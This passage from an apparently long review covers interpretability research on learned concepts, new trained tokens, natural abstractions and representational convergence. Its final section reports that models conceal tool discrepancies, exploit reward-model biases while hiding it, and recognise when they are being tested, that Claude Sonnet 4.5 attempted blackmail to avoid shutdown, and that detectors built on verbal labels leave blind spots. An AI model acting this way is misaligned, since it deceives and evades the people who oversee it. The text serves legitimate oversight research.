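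Another token stood for variety. For each training question, a stronger model wrote several responses, each meant to differ from the earlier ones. The latest served as the chosen response and the one before it as the rejected one. The researchers tested the token on a game where the model guesses a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 69% of the time. Ordinary Gemma nearly always guesses 5 or 7, so even 100 tries would succeed only about 20% of the time. With the new token, its guesses varied much more and it needed far fewer tries.

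In both cases, people taught the model something they wanted. A third experiment went in the opposite direction, using a new word for responses that Gemma rates highly. Gemma rated seven of its own responses to each question from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained the new word on the highest- and lowest-rated ones. Responses to "extremely [new word]" later got an average rating of 3.8, and responses to "extremely not [new word]" got 3.2. The first kind used effusive language. One of the second kind refused to give a recipe, and refusals were often among Gemma's lowest-rated responses. The researchers learned something about Gemma's ratings, but they could also have learned it by reading the highest- and lowest-rated responses. They give no results for the ordinary words "good" and "not good", which might have worked just as well.

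### Asking the model what its new word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts in a larger Gemma model. They also asked the model to describe each word, a method they call self-verbalization. The training examples for each word were responses that fitted the concept, with no definitions.

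The researchers asked the model for synonyms of the new word, then asked it twelve longer questions, such as what responses of this kind are like. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into one instruction. To check a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect.

The score is the share of the gap between ordinary responses and the training examples that a word or description closes. For example, ordinary responses averaged 787 words and the training examples of short responses averaged 90, so a word that brought the average down to about 440 would score 50%. Scores above 100% mean that the responses went further than the examples.

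| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

For most concepts, an English description did nearly as well as the new word, or better. The biggest exception was the use of "like", and the researchers suspect that Gemini based the description partly on how often Gemma wrote "like" in its answers.

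A description can pass this test without being accurate. To create the examples of wrong answers, the researchers asked a model for factually wrong or otherwise flawed responses. The description of the resulting word called for random words, strings of characters and unfinished sentences. Such responses are wrong, so the description scored 127%, but anyone relying on it would misunderstand what the word usually does. Natural language autoencoders have a similar weakness, because a false description can still produce a good reconstruction.

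The researchers also tried five more specific concepts from a set called AxBench, such as references to islands and forms of the word "write". This time Gemma wrote the training examples itself, following an English description of each concept, so the experiment compares the new words directly with plain English. On a scale from 0 to 2, the new words scored between 1.54 and 1.91, and the English descriptions between 1.72 and 1.92. The new words scored slightly higher for three concepts and lower for two.

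### Synonyms that only a machine would choose

When Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of their new word for one-sentence answers, its response described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" as a synonym. They took this for a mistake, but tried asking Gemma for "a lack answer" anyway. Its average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With the same request, Gemini 2.5 Flash's median response fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that seem unrelated to humans but have similar effects on models.

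A request for "a record answer" left the length unchanged, so the effect doesn't come just from asking for some kind of answer. It also appears in both Gemma and Gemini, although both come from Google and may have learned similar associations. But "lack" may be less alien than it looks, since a person given this odd request might also guess that the answer should leave things out.

Some of the other strange synonyms may partly describe what remained of the word each embedding started from. The new word for short answers started from "accurate", and the model gave "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical" as synonyms. The new word for using "like" started from "single", and the model gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". None of these last four synonyms made the model use "like" much more often.

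Sensible synonyms could fail too. Gemma generated the synonyms "detailed", "extensive" and "lengthy" for long answers, but asking for a detailed answer made its responses slightly shorter, and the other two closed only 11% and 13% of the gap. We therefore cannot judge whether a word will steer a model by whether it makes sense to us.

Researchers had seen a similar mismatch before anyone coined words this way. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) examined strings of trained embeddings that make a model perform a task. When the researchers replaced each embedding with the ordinary word nearest to it, the text often had little to do with the task. The problem was worse for larger models and longer strings. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) reports that attempts to make such strings easier to interpret have tended to make them perform worse.

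### New words, fine-tuning and plain instructions

Developers usually change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on examples of what they want. Low-rank fine-tuning is a version that takes less computation and adds small adjustments to some of the model's layers. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, December 2025) compared low-rank fine-tuning with neologism learning on the model Mistral 7B. The comparison used two new words, one for answers under 50 words and one for answers suited to schoolchildren. The table uses the same kind of score as before.

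| Method | Short answers | Answers for children |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English instruction | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| New word | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | −16.5% | 60.3% |
| Both new words at once | 84.5% | 23.4% |

The new words did better than fine-tuning, although training adjusted only 4,096 numbers for each word, compared with about 3.4 million for fine-tuning. But Park and colleagues used the same training settings for both methods and did not search for the best settings for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit, which explains the negative average. The model's median score for short answers was 86.9%.

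The first row matters more for our question. The researchers had used the plain instruction to create the training examples, and it beat the new word for children's answers and nearly matched it for short answers.

This study also provides better evidence that models can describe their new words. Both words started from "general", but the model's synonyms for the children's word included "childlike" and "simple", while those for the other word included "brief" and "succinct". The model occasionally made up words of its own, such as "poornessily", which it explained as making things simple for everyone. Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to produce the new word, which had never appeared in the responses the model was trained on.

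### Do new words combine well?

The reply to the "longer descriptions" objection depends partly on short words being easier to combine. Combining the two words in the last table worked badly, and the seven-concept study had some trouble too. There, two words used together closed 52% of the gap on average when each had been trained with a single wording of the prompt. Training on more varied prompts raised this to 76%.

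In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) compared combinations of new tokens with combinations of English instructions. They trained 15 tokens to have the same effects as instructions such as "Answer in French", and one more token to mean "and". The hardest tests included at least one requirement that was left out of the "and" token's training. On Qwen3-8B, responses met both of two requirements 76.9% of the time with the new tokens, compared with 71.8% with English instructions. With three requirements, the figures were 59.5% and 54.0%.

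The advantage depended on the trained "and". When the researchers put the tokens next to each other without it, success fell to 62.1% for two requirements and 33.2% for three, well below plain English. The advantage also varied between models. With three requirements, the tokens did better than English on four of seven models, one of them by only 0.1 percentage points, and worse on the other three. Using the tokens and English instructions together usually worked best. The English instructions were short, so the study doesn't test whether a new word combines better than a long description.

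In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) found some evidence that a name can help a model more than a definition. They asked several models to apply XOR, which compares two binary digits and gives 1 only if they differ. Every prompt included three worked examples, and adding the name "XOR" improved accuracy considerably more than adding a definition. Neither helped with XNOR, the opposite operation, whose name is about 15 times rarer in books. The name "XOR" probably helped because the models had seen it used in many contexts. A short name may therefore help a model only after the model has seen it used often.

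The same researchers trained new words for operations on strings of digits, such as moving every digit one place to the right, then tested each word in combination with an operation that had not appeared in its training. Accuracy was 36% and 46% for two words trained only on their own, and rose to 85% and 72% when the training included combinations of up to three operations. In a separate test, words for two kinds of logical argument worked together although the researchers had trained them separately. New words can therefore combine, but apparently not automatically, and it helps to include combinations in their training.

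### A name without understanding

Nearly all of these new words stand for concepts that people had already specified. To create examples of short answers, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues told a model to "Be as concise as possible", and they used similar English instructions for the other six concepts. The tokens in the other studies stand for requirements and skills that the designers could state in a sentence. These experiments show that a single token can replace an English phrase, but they cannot show that English lacked a phrase for the concept.

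One of the concepts is closer to the kind the original argument was about. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a new word for responses that a stronger Gemini model rates as more probable than a reference response. People can state this rule, but they would probably find it hard to recognise such a response by reading it. With the new word, the model produced one 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. But a word for short answers, trained alongside it, produced these more probable responses 72% of the time. Much of what the model learned may therefore have been that shorter answers tend to qualify. The researchers point out that the model didn't rely only on shortness, because it rarely gave short answers when asked for a probable answer with many numbers. However, only 24% of its answers to that request met the probability test.

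Even a new word that steers the model perfectly may mean nothing to the person using it. The model has the word's embedding, a list of thousands of numbers, while the person sees only an invented name and learns what effects it has in prompts. Knowing these effects can be very useful for controlling the model, but it is a poor basis for predicting what the model will do in an unfamiliar case.

The prediction test that *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* suggests for chess concepts would also work for a model's concept of a good response. A person would try to predict which new responses the model will rate highly. None of the experiments with new words included such a test; they measured only whether the model's behaviour changed.

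Researchers could also train a new word for a feature that nobody has been able to label, using passages where the feature is active as examples. The model might then describe what the word means. In the blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt says the goal is to learn about the "alien concepts" that models derive from data, but that nobody yet knows when models can describe what they have learned from examples. Models may be worse at describing concepts that are less closely tied to particular words, and features that nobody can label are likely to be such concepts.

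## Could some learned concepts lie beyond any human description?

A feature that nobody can label may only need a better description. Pierucci and colleagues, writing in September 2026, consider the stronger possibility that a language model uses distinctions "for which no adequate concept exists within the human conceptual repertoire". They call these xeno-representations, after the Greek word for a stranger. A model could also be alien in milder ways, such as outperforming people, pursuing goals its developers never intended, or proposing scientific ideas that no research community would have come up with. People could still understand all of these once someone explained them, whereas a xeno-representation would resist explanation.

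### Finding a feature without knowing what it means

Pierucci and colleagues distinguish between designating a feature and interpreting it, which interpretability papers usually report together. Researchers designate a feature when they give a way to pick it out, such as a catalogue number, a direction or a procedure for detecting it. They interpret the feature when they say in human terms what it distinguishes. For the bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, 34M/31164353 is a designation and "Golden Gate Bridge" is an interpretation. Researchers can designate a feature precisely, measure when it is active and use it to change the model's behaviour before anyone can interpret it.

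Pierucci and colleagues set three conditions for a candidate xeno-representation. First, it must be possible to find it again across a defined range of contexts. Second, changing it must have a reproducible effect on the model's computation or behaviour, which they suggest comparing with the effect of matched random changes. Third, the available interpretation methods must give weak or unstable results, such as labels that differ between attempts, while the representation stays the same.

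The condition about interpretation is the hardest to rely on, because unstable labels show only that current methods have failed. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a candidate may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation. Their claim is therefore ambiguous about what the human repertoire includes. If it includes only the concepts people have now, xeno-representations may well be common, and some of AlphaZero's chess ideas may have been examples until grandmasters studied them. If it includes every concept people could ever acquire, a candidate could meet all three conditions and still not be a xeno-representation.

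Pierucci and colleagues give only hypothetical examples, and none of the studies of feature labels established an actual case in either sense. One hypothetical feature, the "echoid", makes distant places in a text more likely to share some detail of spelling. They say that people could describe it completely, so it would be odd but not a xeno-representation. Another feature responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. The phrase "an expectation that turns out wrong" roughly covers these cases. Pierucci and colleagues ask readers to imagine that the model's own distinction is more precise, but a more precise phrase might also exist.

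They also point out that any two activations have a midpoint. So if a model represents both love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (a result about what mathematical systems can't prove about themselves), there is a point halfway between them. People have no concept for that point. As Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge, it is interesting only if the model uses it.

*Asking without Telling* (2020) had already looked for a model's own categories without naming them first. The researchers trained a classifier to answer a yes-or-no question about language by first sorting the examples into groups that nobody had specified. The groups showed which distinctions were present in the representations of two early language models, BERT and ELMo. Some went beyond the standard categories that linguists had annotated, such as a division between large and small numbers, which the researchers described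 easily. This is only weak evidence against xeno-representations, though, since a category that nobody could describe would be much harder to notice and report.

### What counting can and cannot show

Pierucci and colleagues support their claim with a mathematical argument that there are more possible distinctions among a network's internal states than there are descriptions in any language. They define a property as any set of these states, so a state has the property exactly when it is in the set.

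A network with two on-off units has four possible states. We define a property by choosing which states have it, so there are 2⁴ = 16 properties. In general, N states give 2ᴺ properties. Ten on-off units have 1,024 states and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ properties.

Now suppose we describe these properties in 20 words from a lexicon of 50,000. The number of possible strings is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 2³¹²

Even if every string made sense and each described a different property, we could describe at most about one property in every 2⁷¹².

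If a network's activations can take infinitely many values, some properties of its states have no finite description, however long. We can put all finite descriptions into one infinite numbered list, starting with the shortest. We then make an infinite numbered list of different states and define a new property that state 1 has exactly when description 1 does not apply to it, state 2 has exactly when description 2 does not apply to it, and so on. The new property differs from every description on the list in at least one state, so no finite description fits it. This is a version of a 19th-century proof by Georg Cantor. Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has finitely many states, and we could in principle describe any property by listing the states that have it. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that for real networks the problem is the length of the descriptions.

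The arithmetic is right, but it holds for any domain. Ten coins on a table, each showing heads or tails, also have 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, yet we don't conclude that coins have alien concepts. Nearly all of these properties are arbitrary sets of states with nothing in common. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most properties of a network's states are arbitrary too. For them, a property counts as a representation only if it tracks some regularity and the network uses it reproducibly. They agree that experiments are needed to find out how many of these representations people can describe.

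Another, more basic problem is that every feature researchers could isolate by a direction and a threshold already has a finite description, so none is among the properties that Cantor's proof puts out of reach. The trained network, the direction and the threshold above which the feature counts as active can all be written as finitely many numbers, and together these specify exactly when the feature is active. This description is useless to a reader because it identifies the feature without explaining what it means. But the strong claim is about understanding, and we cannot determine which strings people would understand by counting them.

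John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, uses almost the same count to reach nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. Wentworth puts the number of possible rules for sorting pictures of about a megabyte into "apple" and "not apple" at 2 to the power of 2 to the power of a million. A learner that treated all these rules as equally likely would need around 2 to the power of a million examples, but a baby needs only one or two. So the baby must start with strong expectations about which categories are worth naming, and nearly all the others never come into consideration.

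### Why different learners might find the same concepts

Wentworth's explanation is the natural abstraction hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, many different kinds of minds in our world will arrive at roughly the same concepts, and these are mostly the concepts people already use. The concepts mostly summarise the information about a thing that still matters far away from it. A water bottle contains an enormous number of particles, but six numbers are enough to give its position and orientation, and someone across the room rarely needs much more. If the hypothesis is true, researchers should find mostly familiar concepts inside a neural network.

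One reason for doubt, which the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known, is that two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal parts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when this cannot prevent translation. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two separate regions of a gas. Each agent uses some hidden variable to explain why the regions are related. Alice wants a variable Λ that she could work out from Bob's, whatever explanation Bob happens to use. She can be sure of this exactly when Λ meets two conditions:

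P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The first line means that once we know Λ, one region gives no further information about the other. The second means that we could work out Λ from either region alone. Temperature nearly meets both conditions. We can estimate it well from either region, and once we know it, the details of one region give almost no information about the details of a distant one.

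Each region alone must be enough to determine Λ. Suppose Bob memorises everything about the first region and uses that as his variable. It explains the relation between the regions, if clumsily. For Alice to work out Λ from what Bob knows, the first region must therefore determine Λ. Bob could equally have memorised the second region, so that region must determine it too. If Alice's variable combined the temperature with the position of one molecule in the first region, Bob could not determine it by tracking only temperature.

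The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and records whether heads or tails was the majority in each batch. The two majorities will usually match, and seeing either batch leaves an average of only about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves an average of at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

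This guarantee holds only under assumptions that exclude the cases that matter most to the strong claim. Alice and Bob must already agree in their predictions. If a network predicts something better than people can, as AlphaZero does in chess, the theorem doesn't guarantee that people have any variable from which to work out the network's. Variables that meet both conditions do not always exist. Λ may also depend on Bob's variable in a way too complicated for Bob ever to calculate. Wentworth granted in the AXRP interview that people may have missed some natural concepts, and said in 2022 that the theory could not yet handle mathematical concepts at all. *Natural Abstractions*, a LessWrong review of this research programme, sets out formal proofs of several of its results but criticises its progress and methods.

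### Do networks actually converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposes that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. The paper gives three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, if one exists. And networks tend to learn simple solutions, which narrows the possibilities.

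They also prove that certain learners would converge in an idealised world. These learners have to judge whether two observations occurred close together in time, and the best way to do so is to make the similarity of two events match

log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

up to a constant. If a cup and a saucer each appear in 1% of scenes, chance alone would put them together in 0.01%. If they actually appear together in 0.5%, the ratio is 50. A learner that sees only photographs and a learner that reads only descriptions would find the same ratio, provided that every event has exactly one photograph and one description of its own. Real observations lose information. Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and whether words can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse.

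To test the hypothesis on real networks, Huh and colleagues compared which items each network represents as similar. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did. To compare vision with language, they used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model placed closest to it, then counted how many of their captions were among the ten that the language model placed closest to the first picture's caption. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the agreement reached only 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. With 1,024 pairs, chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

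Some measures of similarity between models' representations rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes. When representations have many dimensions and there are few test items, unrelated representations can score as similar by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high best score is more likely to occur by chance.

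Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that the pictures and captions no longer match, and repeat the entire comparison many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. This shows how high the score can get by luck. They take a threshold that lucky scores exceed only about 5% of the time and calculate

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

They count anything below zero as zero. If the observed score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.30, the calibrated score is 0.14.

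Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows the correlation between each measure of similarity and the language model's ability.

| Measure | What it compares | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centered kernel alignment | Similarities between all pairs of items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The overall shape of the two representations | 0.89 | 0.39 |
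| Neighbour overlap | Each item's ten nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

They conclude that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but they found little evidence of convergence on the distances between items or on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. Videos gave the same pattern as pictures, at least with the larger video models.

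In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the calibration can itself remove a trend. The score that the best pair of layers would get by chance grows with the number of dimensions a model effectively uses. For one family of language models, calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85, and they could predict that fall from features of individual models alone. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the trend kept its direction after calibration. They therefore regard convergence of the overall arrangement as an open question.

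Neighbour overlap has its own weakness, because it depends on how many items are in the test. Koepke and colleagues found in 2026 that it collapses in larger collections if the number of neighbours stays fixed. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this collapse to scale. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 cover the closest 1% of the collection, while ten out of a million cover a far smaller region, so matching them requires much finer agreement. Two networks might both place a photograph of a heron among other water birds but group the water birds quite differently.

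### Agreement between networks is not understanding by people

All these studies compare whole representations, so two networks could score high even if one has individual features that the other lacks. And as Pierucci and colleagues point out, two networks can converge on a distinction that has no adequate human description. The experiments on altered photographs give a mild example, since separately trained classifiers used some of the same tiny pixel patterns that people don't normally notice.

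Convergence would count more directly against the strong claim if networks were also converging with people. Some evidence suggests they are. Huh and colleagues cite studies in which networks' representations match brain activity or people's judgements of which pictures look alike. They also found that a map of colours built from how often colours occur together in photographs resembles one built from text, and that both resemble the arrangement of colours in human perception. But people wrote the text and took the photographs with cameras designed for human eyes. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often set out to build systems that imitate people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

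They also limit their hypothesis to systems that do many different tasks. A network that only predicts protein structure may find shortcuts that have little to do with anything else. If so, unfamiliar concepts are more likely to be found in specialised networks whose inputs people never perceive directly than in chatbots that learned from human writing.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even when networks converge on the same representation, this alone does not settle what the representation is about, because the networks may all have learned the same misleading correlation. For example, if nearly all photographs of cows show them on grass, many networks might share a feature that mixes cows and grass, and "cow" would be the wrong label for it. The paper suggests looking instead at how a system uses its representations in a task.

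### Grue, or why a strange category can be easy to describe

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that a category can be well defined and still seem unnatural. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen future date, such as 1 January 2040, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. We expect emeralds first examined in 2041 to be green, yet the evidence so far fits both words equally well.

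Goodman argued that "green" is not simpler than "grue" just because its definition doesn't mention a date, since which word needs a date depends on the words we start with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

"Grue" is a very strange category, but one English sentence was enough to define it. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Wentworth for AXRP, mentions an equally strange object from philosophy, made up of random bits of Jupiter, Mars and someone's hat, which also takes only a few words to describe. A xeno-representation would have to be the reverse, a concept that is natural for the network but that we can't describe.

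Goodman's point about starting words suggests how a concept could come close to being indescribable. One direction in a network's activations might take a page of English to describe, just as "green" needs a clumsy definition in a language built on "grue". If the network's basic distinctions were further from ours, the description could fill a book, and eventually become too long for anyone to hold in mind. Jerrold Katz accepted that some sentences are too long to hold in mind, even while arguing that every language can express every proposition. This is the most plausible version of the strong claim, and the limit in it is human memory and patience rather than language.

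In Goodman's example, "green" and "grue" will get the same score if researchers test the labels only on material like the network's training data. A network may be unlikely to learn "grue" on its own, but it can learn even more arbitrary categories. Filan notes that networks can memorise random classes for pictures made of random pixels, although this takes longer than learning from real photographs.

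### Could a single feature be untranslatable?

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, distinguish two ways meaning in an AI system could be foreign to us. The system might have alien content, representing things no human represents, or it might have an alien metasemantics, where its words and states get their meanings in a different way from ours. In the abstract of a talk, *Alien Contents and Alien Metasemantics*, they call much of this exploratory and say they mainly want to persuade people that it is possible. Matti Eklund, a philosopher whose reply to them focuses on alien content, treats the question of whether AI systems genuinely understand language as separate.

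Cappelen and Dever ask how we could recognise alien content as content. In a 1974 essay, the philosopher Donald Davidson gave a reason to think we could not. Our evidence that a creature is speaking a language comes from interpreting its sounds, and to do that we have to find the creature mostly right, by our own standards, about the things around it. If we could translate none of the sounds, we would have no grounds for calling them a language. Davidson concluded that the idea of a completely untranslatable way of thinking makes no sense.

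This argument doesn't apply directly to a language model, which writes English that we understand. Pierucci and colleagues expect many of the model's features to match human concepts and claim only that some do not.

Davidson also considered cases where translation only partly fails. Suppose we understand most of what a speaker says, but the speaker applies one word to some odd things. We could say that the speaker has a different concept, or that they share our concept and have some false beliefs. Davidson thought that no evidence could force us to choose. The same doubt arises for a feature that is active on broken promises, surprising endings in music and a few computer programs. The feature may track something we have no concept for, or it may track broken expectations and activate on the programs by mistake.

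Researchers studying a network, however, have evidence that Davidson's interpreter lacked. They can switch the feature off for the programs alone and measure whether the network's predictions get worse. If the predictions do get worse, the programs are part of what makes the feature useful, and there is little reason to call them mistakes. Researchers can also establish that the feature exists without translating it, by locating it and measuring its effects. Davidson's argument therefore does not rule out xeno-representations as parts of a working network.

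Davidson's argument has more force against calling features concepts. A feature makes no statements, so an interpreter has nothing to judge true or false, and on Davidson's view we would have no reason to credit it with a meaning. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) discuss less demanding theories. On one of them, a feature represents something if training shaped it to do so, and it makes an error when it activates on anything else. A feature could meet this standard even if no human word names what it represents.

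What we could conclude from finding a xeno-representation depends on which theory is right. Some cells in the visual cortex of monkeys respond to patterns that short English descriptions don't capture, and human brains presumably contain similar cells. These cells help monkeys and people see, but we don't usually conclude that either has concepts beyond human description.

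## What can oversight based on verbal labels miss?

A feature can drive harmful behaviour whether or not it counts as a concept. Developers test, monitor and audit their models to catch such behaviour, mostly by looking for properties that people have named in advance. If a name poorly matches the feature the model learned, a check can miss the behaviour even when it is done correctly.

### Where the words come in

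Verbal labels first affect oversight when developers decide what to test for. Pierucci and colleagues list the usual targets, including deception, power seeking, flattery and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Someone has to define each of these before anyone can build a scenario that might provoke it. The tests can show whether a model has one of the listed properties, but nobody builds tests for properties that aren't on the list.

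The list can also contain the wrong property. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied an early version of the company's model o3. They found it hard to say whether the model thought it was in a test, because its written reasoning used words such as "evaluation" and "training" somewhat interchangeably. They also pushed its activations towards "evaluation" or towards "deployment", meaning real use. This improved its behaviour on some tests and worsened it on others, and sometimes a push in either direction stopped the misconduct. They concluded that evaluation versus deployment is "not the correct concept, at least for this model". They now use a broader term, "metagaming", for any reasoning about rewards or oversight outside the story of the scenario.

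The next step is often to train a detector on examples that people have sorted by the chosen word. *OwlSight* (2026) describes a more flexible detector, where the user writes what to look for in ordinary language and one program checks another model's written reasoning for it. It performed well across 11 categories, and small changes in wording made little difference. This makes it easy to add categories, but someone still has to put each one into words.

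Labelling features causes a different error. If developers monitor a harmful feature under a poor label, some alarms will come from passages that the label plainly doesn't describe. A reader is likely to dismiss these alarms as noise, even when they are correct. A developer who searches a list of labels for features worth monitoring may never select this one.

Finally, a single word in an auditor's report could mislead its reader, as a case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum whose answer was 491, using a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Its natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in English, referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered a mismatch, not that it had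 planned to deceive anyone. A separate method supported part of this account by showing that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. If an auditor had reported only "we found deception", a reader could have concluded that the model had planned to deceive someone.

### A perfect detector of the wrong thing

In the overlap example from the first section, a feature was active on 100 passages and a one-word label was true of 150, with 60 passages in common. Suppose the feature drives a harmful act, and developers build a detector that flags exactly the passages the label is true of. Of its 150 alarms, 60 are correct and 90 are false, and it misses the other 40 passages where the feature is active.

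Developers would not discover this with the usual test, in which they ask people to mark the passages the word describes and then compare those marks with the detector's alarms.

| | Tested against people's labels | Tested against the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Cases caught | 150 of 150 | 60 of 100 |
| False alarms | 0 | 90 |

Testing the detector on more labelled passages would only confirm the perfect score. More training could not help either, because the annotators would mark the 40 missed passages as negative examples, and the detector would learn to ignore them more reliably. If the detector caught only 90% of the passages that fit the label, the developers would report 90%, but it would catch only about 54 of the 100 harmful passages, assuming its mistakes were evenly spread.

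A better description reduces the error. The longer phrase in the same example was true of 110 passages and shared 90 with the feature, so a perfect detector of that phrase would miss ten of the feature's passages and raise 20 false alarms. But developers need evidence other than the label to discover that the description is inadequate. If the harmful act leaves a trace, such as deleted files, they can check which deletions the detector missed. A hidden intention may leave no trace for them to check.

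### What the verbal tools have found

Tools that translate activations into words have nevertheless found things that models did not mention. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Its training included documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because, according to the study, reward models give such recipes higher scores.

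An AI agent then had to find the single motive behind the odd behaviour, without access to the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. The researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the motive. Another model graded the agents' reports, using a rubric that the researchers had adjusted to match their own judgements of 22 reports.

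This is a large improvement, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time and didn't find significantly more of the individual quirks. The autoencoder mainly helped them connect a quirk they had already seen to the idea of exploiting reward models. The results also depended on the layer. The output of autoencoders for a later layer often included particular biases but never the motive.

The same tool suggested that Claude often represents being tested without saying so. The researchers had the autoencoder describe the activations at 50 random tokens in each response, and counted the response if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. They counted responses to 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, and in less than 1% of real conversations on Claude's website.

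Nobody can observe directly whether a model suspects a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed when it should. They compared tests with real use, and they also pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. This raised or lowered the measure as expected on all six tests they tried. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look like ordinary requests. The measure fell or stayed the same, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

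These checks support using the measure for comparisons but not as an absolute rate. In one test, the measure detected suspicion of being tested less often than the model openly stated it, apparently because the 50 tokens usually missed that part of the response. The measure also erred in the other direction, counting two of 50 internal coding sessions as showing awareness when both were conversations about designing evaluations. The word "evaluation" fit those conversations, but the model had not necessarily concluded that it was being evaluated.

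*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports similar results with the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into single tokens. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an office assistant that learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. To test whether these readings mattered, the researchers removed the directions for 28 such tokens from the model's activations. The share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Whatever these directions represent, they helped prevent blackmail, although the model didn't attempt it in most cases even without them.

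The researchers chose the 28 tokens from those that ranked highly on these prompts, keeping only those that clearly referred to something artificial. This was sensible for testing an idea about artificiality, but it would have excluded a token that ranked just as highly and had no obvious meaning, however much that token influenced the model.

People had the concepts of exploiting a reward, being tested and being fake long before these experiments. The tools showed that a model was using these concepts where its output gave no sign of it. The experiments provide little evidence about how the same tools would handle a distinction that people have no word for. It would probably appear as the nearest familiar word or not appear at all.

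### Ordinary words in unusual senses

Many reasoning models write out their working in English, which seems to make oversight easier, though a word in this text may not mean what a reader expects. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared o3 at different points in the training that improved its abilities, before any safety training. It rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" early on, but later used them more often, and increasingly to refer to something outside the scenario that was monitoring or scoring it.

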